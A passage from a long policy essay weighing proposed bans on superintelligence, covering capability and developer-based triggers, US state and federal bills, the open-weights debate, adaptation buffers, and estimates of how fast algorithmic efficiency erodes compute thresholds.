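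The redactions matter less to a regulator than to the public, because a government department could demand the evidence and read it in private. The uncertainty is a bigger problem, because a prosecutor seeking a 20-year prison sentence has to prove the trait beyond reasonable doubt, and even evaluators with unusual access could not settle how to interpret the evidence.

The tests also become outdated as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a METR study of public models, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it, and a replacement made of longer tasks costs more to write and to compare with human experts. A capability trigger doesn't lose its effect the way a fixed compute threshold does, but testers have to keep writing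 harder tests, just as rule-makers have to keep revising a compute threshold.

For the first precursor, testing the model alone may not be enough, because how much an AI speeds up research also depends on the company's staff, chips and working methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems. Officials could collect such facts about an organisation only if they already knew about it.

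### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, because reasoning models gain so much from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when they answer. They suggest that a law could instead cover companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year.

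Proponents of regulating developers also point out that many risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect its weights from thieves, for example, or use a powerful system internally for months before announcing it. Rules about the company can cover these risks, much as regulators supervise a bank as a whole rather than license each loan. Such rules would also spare start-ups and universities the paperwork.

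Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about ordinary regulation and do not propose a ban on superintelligence, but a ban could use their approach by requiring every company above the threshold to get permission for frontier work. The charter in the Sanders–Casar bill is partly such a rule. This kind of rule is appealing when methods keep improving, because a company with a billion-dollar research budget remains covered even if its next model needs a tenth of the compute.

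States have already tried two ways of defining which developers a law covers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its heaviest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislators agreed to amend it toward California's revenue test.

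Revenue is easier to check than spending, since companies already report it to tax authorities. But a ban based on revenue would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, so a ban should probably count spending. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without releasing a product.

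Both state laws also rely on compute, so they needed rules for models built from existing ones. California's law adds the compute used in the original training run to any that a developer later uses to fine-tune the model or train it with reinforcement learning. A tiny firm that improved an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could therefore count as a frontier developer, though its low revenue would exempt it from the heaviest duties. New York's legislature addressed distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the same abilities. The version it passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This was meant to stop developers from avoiding a threshold by copying a model, but plenty of useful distillation costs far less than $5 million.

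These state rules require reports and safety plans but do not forbid training, and they may not last. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A ban that borrowed California's or New York's definition would have to come from Congress.

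A ban that lists developers by name needs no definitions. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of their own technology.

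If the plaintiffs won, a judge could enforce the order against five organisations with known offices and large assets, without deciding what superintelligence is. But a court order generally binds only the defendants and those acting with them, so it would not bind DeepSeek or a new company that hired the defendants' former engineers. Several of the defendants have also published weights, which would remain available after an order to stop development.

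### Release and construction as triggers

Two other Senate bills would act at different points. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to put any system trained with more than 10^26 operations through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying it, and would fine those who don't at least $1 million a day. The bill counts releasing an open-source system as deployment. Its definition of superintelligence contains the phrase about easy modification that Sanders and Casar used a year later.

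Counting publication as deployment is a sensible answer to the timing problem, because testers can examine a finished model while only one organisation holds it. But the threshold of 10^26 operations is thirty times what DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took, so a developer could use ten times as much computing and still publish the result without a test.

Sanders's earlier bill, S. 4214, dates from March 2026 and does not address models. The text printed by the U.S. Senate (2026) would impose a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI. congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* describes it as also stopping upgrades to large AI data centres and restricting exports of key hardware to countries without comparable laws. Construction is hard for officials to miss. But existing centres could still be used to train models,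 and each improvement in methods would let them produce more capable ones without new construction.

### One published model under each rule

Suppose a laboratory abroad, which has no American office and isn't on any list of developers, trains a strong model with 5 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights. A firm in Ohio with 20 employees and $3 million in revenue downloads them and adds 5 × 10^22 operations of reinforcement learning, which would cost around $70,000 in chip rental at DeepSeek's assumed price. The improved model turns out to run AI experiments well enough to speed up research greatly.

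| Rule | Foreign laboratory | Ohio firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar pause, 10^25 operations | Below the threshold | Below it, even counting the original training |
| Sanders–Casar ban on precursor traits | Applies if the original has a trait, but American courts could hardly reach the laboratory | Applies to developing, possessing and using the model |
| S. 2938, 10^26 operations | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
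| S. 4214, data centre moratorium | No American site, though export limits might reduce its supply of chips | Rents existing chips |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Too little compute | Too little compute and revenue |
| Spending of $1 billion a year | Depends on its budget and on jurisdiction | Far too small |
| Lawsuit against five companies | Not a defendant | Not a defendant |

The MIRI agreement would require the firm to ask permission, and would forbid the original run if the laboratory's country had joined. Of the American rules, only the precursor ban clearly covers the firm. But nothing about the firm's computing, revenue or buildings would prompt an official to test its model. If officials used compute to choose which developers to test, they would miss firms like this one, which is the weakness a capability rule was supposed to fix.

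If the laboratory had used 2 × 10^25 operations, the result would depend on whether the original training counts. If it does, the firm would be working on an advanced AI system and would need a federal charter for a $70,000 project, as would anyone who fine-tunes the same download to answer customers' letters. If it does not, the firm could continue until somebody tests what it has made.

A regulator could do better by testing published models directly. It would not need the foreign laboratory's permission to download the weights, try the cheap modifications and warn the public about what it found. That would be a good use of the new department's staff, and the tests might show which improvements to look for. But the tests would come after publication, and they would not reveal the Ohio firm's version if the firm kept it on its own machines.

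## The case that a ban cannot hold and that openness and defence work better

Opponents of a ban expect firms like the one in Ohio to be common, so they think officials would either miss most offenders or have to watch an enormous number of people. Some opponents add that publishing models is good in itself. Others accept that AI may become dangerous but would put effort into defences instead of a ban. These arguments are separate, so someone who thought open models harmful could still expect a ban on them to fail.

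Much of the debate is about nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can get powerful AI, usually to keep it from terrorists and criminals. A superintelligence ban is meant to stop anyone from building one kind of system, so some objections to nonproliferation only partly apply to it.

### Why enforcement would have to keep widening

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that many organisations already share their complete code, data and training methods. Training also keeps getting cheaper, and people with bad intentions can ignore a licensing rule. Governments can inspect data centres for as long as training requires them, but after that, they write, effective restrictions "would require increasingly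 draconian measures".

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares algorithmic progress to a world in which a small nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

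The MIRI draft sets a limit of 16 unmonitored chips. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, as its drafters estimate, that limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. If the research ban only partly worked, governments would have to monitor both researchers and ever smaller clusters.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which authorities would keep a global registry of computing hardware, record each chip's chain of custody, check buyers' identities, and track where chips are after sale. Such rules are tolerable when the buyers are cloud companies, but they would be much harder to accept if they covered everyone with a gaming computer.

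In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear controls were costly but could at least rely on enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, and that AI has no equivalent. They expect governments serious about nonproliferation to move from restricting chips to restricting open-weight releases, and then access to private models. They ask advocates of strong measures to say where they would stop, for instance whether they would restrict the movement of researchers between countries.

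Governments have already begun to control access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). To control access to an open model, a government would have to act before its release.

MIRI specifies limits, though its technical body could change them. The largest training runs still depend on chips from a very narrow supply chain, so the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is too strong. Toner distinguishes between frontier targets, which are the most advanced systems at any time, and fixed-capability targets, such as AI that can help a novice attack the power grid. Export controls won't stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of groups able to build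 a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips.

At first, only leading developers could probably build superintelligence, so a ban on it has better prospects than a ban on AI that helps hackers. But MIRI thinks the halt may have to last for decades, and over that time better methods would put superintelligence within reach of more people. The argument that a ban cannot hold is therefore weak against a short pause but strong against a permanent ban that does not restrict research.

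### The compute threshold as a weak point

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, called the compute thresholds that the United States and the European Union had just adopted "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither government had justified the number it chose, and no model then in use reached the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

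Much of the evidence consists of small models beating large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, though, because Llama's developers trained it on more text, about 15 trillion tokens against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the six-times rule, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10^24, so the better model used roughly a fifth of the compute. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would still have placed the weaker model higher. Hooker pursued the theme in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*.

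Hooker suggested replacing fixed numbers with a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several performance measures. That would work for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but it would be a poor basis for a ban. The top few percent of models will be more capable next year than this year, so the limit would rise as the technology advanced.

Supporters of compute rules concede much of this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for regulating compute, accepts that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms it proposes. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call thresholds one tool among many and treat capability tests as a supplement. That is a good answer for ordinary regulation, where a badly placed threshold means some unnecessary paperwork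 or a missed report, but a ban has to rely on the threshold much more heavily.

People can also make a model more capable without training a new one. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a technique in which a model generates many answers to a question and repeatedly combines them. With it, an open model of 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's much better-resourced o3-mini. Once somebody publishes a technique like this, anyone with the weights and enough chips can use it. Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, would keep rules on models but add rules on the organisations, cloud services and larger systems that use them.

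ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) that China will not stop because the United States does, so under the Sanders–Casar bill Americans would lose medical and economic benefits without removing the danger. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, but ITIF's objection holds until China signs one. The objection has less force against the MIRI agreement, which the United States and China would lead together.

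### The case for open release

The arguments for openness became a national issue in July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the best American systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes this as a shock to Silicon Valley. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. Four days later, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Nvidia's website.

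The letter argues that open models let start-ups, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. It also argues that they create competition among model developers, cloud providers and chip makers, and let customers keep their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, the signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to simulate and detect attacks, and that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't see.

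Many of the signatories have money at stake. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models. But OpenAI and Google, which do sell closed models, signed soon afterwards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

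The federal government had seemed to agree in July 2025, when the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to release open models. The talk of a ban a year later suggests that officials support open models as a way to compete with China, but are less supportive when the models are Chinese.

Narayanan and Kapoor add two arguments that don't depend on any company's commercial interests. If a few models underlie most software, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in all the software built on that model, as computer worms did in the 2000s, when most offices ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees have the deep access that some safety research requires.

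The letter's comparison with open-source software, where many programmers find and fix flaws, is less convincing. A software patch protects the person who installs it, but a model's safeguards are meant to restrain the person who runs it, and that person can keep the old copy or remove the safeguards. By the letter's own account, modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists harms that open models had already caused, including fake intimate images of real people and sexual images of children.

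Nearly all the benefits in the letter also come from models far below superintelligence, so a ban would remove them only if it covered such models. Losing those benefits is a serious objection to MIRI's 10^24 limit, but a much weaker one to a ban that applied only to systems able to disempower humanity, if officials could test for that ability.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, thinks a ban would itself concentrate power. He debated it in late 2025 with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball argued that researchers can't use speculation to establish whether a superintelligence is safe, so somebody would have to build at least large parts of one. Under a ban, he argued, only an approved group could do that, and it would become a monopoly or a cartel of governments. He also thought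 that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want, such as one that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics.

Tegmark replied that a law needs no definition of superintelligence. As with medicines, companies would have to persuade independent experts that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. The maker of a very powerful system would also have to show that it could keep the system under control. For a company that publishes weights, this standard might amount to a prohibition.

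### Using the delay to prepare

Toner agrees with the open-source community that permanent nonproliferation would fail, but thinks the dangers would remain and still need a response. The first developer to reach a new capability usually pays a great deal for it, but the price of matching it then falls quickly, until people with ordinary budgets can afford it. Her alternative is to use this interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare defences, because defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do.

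Bernardi and colleagues give GPT-3 as an early example. Training it in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new capabilities private for a while, and researchers can get better at predicting them so that preparation starts earlier. When OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its Deep Research system was close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

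Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by the stage at which they prevent or reduce harm. Suppose terrorists use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance through better detection of intruders and international agreements to prosecute them. Defence stops an attempt from succeeding, perhaps by using AI to find and patch the grid's flaws first. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans to restart the grid. Governments would repeatedly identify threats, choose responses and measure whether they worked.

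Staged release, in which a developer gives a few users access before the public, would give defenders a head start. Publishing the weights ends the staging, since everyone gets the model on the same day. An open-weight developer could still preserve part of the head start by giving software companies and hospitals access to the finished model some months before publication.

Computer security offers a precedent for this approach. Automated tools have found software flaws faster than any human for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that they were free to download. Defenders used them too, with better access to the systems under test, and the tools became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier arrival of internet worms was painful, when teenagers could take down major websites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and small government agencies at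 real risk.

They think governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is bad at, while restricting a handful of companies takes a single order from the president. If they are right, this is a problem for their own proposal, because the buffer may pass with little done. Researchers are also still working out how to measure a society's readiness, the subject of *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), so officials may not know whether they have done enough.

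### Attacks that favour the attacker

Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises some of the strongest doubts about defence in *Our position on open-weights models*. He agrees that openness helps competition and gives customers control, but he does not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology. A capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years at best, as it did with Covid vaccines.

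Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack takes much more than information. The attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies. These measures help against every attacker, whether or not they use AI. The argument is persuasive as long as meeting those requirements stays difficult. Amodei fears that AI will make it easy, and Anthropic wants mandatory tests for this before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

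The same buffer might be long enough for many cyberattacks but far too short for a new virus, because software companies can sometimes fix a flaw in days, while vaccinating a country takes much longer. Toner accepts that the strategy may fail if progress is very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking.

Prohibitionists can also argue that even a temporary delay is worthwhile. Few of their opponents deny this. Toner supports holding back open releases for a while, and Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on models. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, which Bernardi's co-author Markus Anderljung wrote with Julian Hazell, argues that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary. But Kapoor and Narayanan think that nonproliferation gains a few months at most, and that a government relying on it would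 be badly exposed if a breakthrough made training cheap.

A ban could provide a much longer buffer than secrecy does, because nobody can copy or steal a system that nobody has built. But defenders would have a poorer idea of what to prepare for. Toner's buffer starts when people can see from a frontier model what is coming, and under a successful ban no such model would exist.

### Whether anyone could defend against a superintelligence

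These arguments may not address prohibitionists' main concern, which is AI that escapes human control. Vaccines and software patches defend against people who misuse AI. Toner says her argument doesn't cover loss of control, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help with it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might be necessary if AI became a superintelligence.

They consider that outcome highly speculative. They expect companies to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones, and they see deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can study by examining a model's internals. Ball is less sceptical about the technology. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with him, reports that Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent but doubts that it would have godlike powers. *What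 if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball, objects that an AI would only need to be better than humans, not all-powerful, to defeat humanity.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide measures for resilience into four groups. Measures in three of the groups, such as protecting the press, funding research on risks and building early warning systems, would help however AI develops, and a government could combine them with a ban. The fourth group includes encouraging open models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that changed course could only stop further releases, so caution requires deciding before a model is published.

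### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Evidence could settle a good part of this dispute. Testers can measure how much a model helps novices with biology, and investigators can study how attackers actually use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say few researchers have done. The length of the buffer and the number of chips a dangerous training run needs are also factual questions. The answers may differ by field, and if they do, a single policy for all open models would be a mistake.

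The danger of a superintelligence is also a question of fact, but nobody can test one yet. In the debate with Tegmark, Ball put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01 percent, then wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who signed the call for a ban, could see no argument that would lower his estimate below 1 percent.

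People who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to do under that much uncertainty, because the choice depends on their values. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies built on such estimates, and argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tegmark would put the burden of proof on the companies, as the law does for medicines.

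The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against "a wide spectrum of civilizational vulnerabilities". A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that Bostrom doesn't want everyone watched on a mere suspicion, and thinks mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions. MIRI's drafters believe the stakes of superintelligence are at least that high, yet they think it would be wrong to monitor home computers. If their research ban failed and dangerous training became possible on home computers, they would have to either accept such monitoring or give up the prohibition.

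## How quickly efficiency gains erode a compute threshold

How soon dangerous training could reach home computers depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Estimates range from a factor of about 2 per year to a factor of 60. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep it out of reach for more than six years at the slowest rate and just over one year at the fastest.

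### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure efficiency gains by comparing how much compute developers needed to reach the same result in different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition and found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less training compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

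Language models are harder to compare, because developers usually improved their methods and enlarged their runs at the same time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated the two statistically. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data and error at predicting standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts the error from the number of parameters and training tokens, and let both inputs count for more each year:

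effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)

effective data = data × e^(b × years)

Since training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. The same study's estimate of a 7.2-fold gain from the transformer is also imprecise, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

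These figures stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training. Compounded over nine years, they imply a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain that large. They also warn against concluding that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

A second study with the same lead author measured what models can do instead of how well they predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests, and placed all the models on a single scale of capability. To find out how much capability compute buys, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so the differences come from compute. They credited the rest of the rise in capability to better methods:

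capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The return on compute, k, averaged 0.168, and the quality of the methods, b, rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given level of performance therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate of k is weak because it rests on twelve models from one company. The first Llama family implies a factor of 5 a year, the second a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to drop it. The full range is 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of 9 a year.

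### Gains that appear only at large scale

Both studies assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested, including the transformer, cut compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the type of network that language researchers commonly used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after including generous estimates from other papers for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, they reached only about 76, far below 22,000.

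They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets, the advantage becomes 352 times. A better balance between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. At 10^16 FLOP the total might be only 20 times, or 1.3 times a year.

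The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion for every token, so applying the results to models of that size requires a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. But it is the best evidence that a developer with little compute gains less from new methods than the headline rates suggest.

This helps a ban only modestly. The small training runs in these experiments are far smaller than any a treaty would regulate. The MIRI draft lets anyone train with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate the 3,360-fold gain at almost exactly that scale. Developers under the cap therefore already have most of the benefit of the transformer. Scale dependence would protect the cap only against future methods that need more than 10^24 FLOP to work well.

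It also makes any single rate misleading. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but gains nothing compared with ordinary transformers. A regulator needs to know how much less compute next year's methods will need than this year's at the scale of the cap, and none of these studies measured that.

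### Estimates from 2026

Newer work has widened the range of estimates. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts efficiency gains at 3 to 60 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3 as a cautious figure and multiplies it by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for higher spending, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Most of these numbers come from earlier measurements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

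AI companies could do better, because they can test old and new methods side by side. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies work out how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match their newest model. In Davidson's invented example, the new model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the old methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of about 3 times. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold annual gains come from calculations like this.

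Part of such a gain comes from running the new methods at a larger scale. Davidson would also test them at the previous year's compute, which in the same example gives 2.5. Under a cap, developers can't enlarge their runs, so a regulator should ask for the second figure.

An official who tracked pre-training loss might tighten a compute cap much faster than one who tracked capability scores. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about what that means.

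### How long a threshold lasts

If a capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves g times a year, then:

compute needed after t years = C / g^t

It falls to a threshold T after log(C/T) / log(g) years. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the formula gives these times:

| Annual gain (g) | Basis | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
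| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024), rounded | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | Rumours that Davidson mentions | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 | Top of Barnett's range | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Lowering the cap tenfold makes it last only 2.1 years longer at g = 3 and 1.3 years longer at g = 6. How long a cap lasts also depends on how much compute a superintelligence would take with today's methods, which nobody knows. If the figure is 10^28 FLOP, every entry in the 10^24 column doubles.

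The formula also assumes that g stays constant, but it could easily fall. Tadepalli points out that AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, so each further improvement takes more effort. A cap might also slow the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until somebody has enough compute to use it. But it also offers another explanation for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found, which is that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because companies were building ever larger runs. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work in small ones.

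Progress could also speed up, most obviously because AI systems now do much of the research. METR credits AI with 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) puts the share below half, because Anthropic was probably giving its researchers more compute at the same time. In Tadepalli's earlier simulations, AI progress became self-accelerating in 49 percent of cases, even with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. In those cases g would rise every year and the table would be far too optimistic.

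Hernandez and Brown give another reason to expect faster gains, which is that efficiency may often improve most quickly while developers are still trying to make a capability possible. The published rates mostly describe how fast developers reduced the compute needed to repeat existing results. The compute required for a system that nobody has built could fall much faster without anyone being able to measure it.

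### What sixteen chips could do

The MIRI drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, which implies about 10^15 operations a second from each chip. That is the chip's full peak in 16-bit arithmetic, or half its peak in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used. At half the 16-bit peak, the same work would take twice as long.

By the drafters' figures, a threefold gain in efficiency cuts the two-year run for a model of equal capability to eight months, and a sixfold gain cuts it to four.

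In practice, an owner who expected methods to keep improving would not start a two-year run, because it would be better to wait and train for a shorter time with newer methods. If the owner can't change methods during a run, the best length for the final run is 1/ln(g) years, which is about eleven months at g = 3 and under seven at g = 6. In eleven months, 16 chips perform about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. These owners would therefore rarely reach the training cap of 10^24, and the limit on cluster size would be nearly the only constraint on them.

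By the same reasoning, 16 chips could produce a model equal to one that takes 10^26 FLOP today after about 5.8 years at g = 3, or about 3.8 years at g = 6, counting both the wait and the training. Both figures assume that the new methods reach the public, which MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent, and that they work on such a small cluster, which the findings of Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

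### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research.

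The news alarmed some supporters of compute treaties. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes post-training, and called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such scheme, Plan A, would publish new algorithms on the theory that every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored.

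Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum, replied that "most" allows the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and methods found since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. These numbers are Nesov's guesses. Anthropic has not given figures for individual models, and a ceiling of 10^26 is compatible with a wide range of true values.

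Even so, the disclosure brings the dates closer. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would fit under MIRI's cap after 3.6 years at g = 3, or 2.2 years at g = 6. The disclosure also shows how easily a legal threshold can end up above the systems legislators had in mind.

Anthropic's figure seems to cover the same stages of training that California's SB 53 counts toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so most of this year's Claude models probably fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the reports that the law requires for each new frontier model would not cover the models below it.

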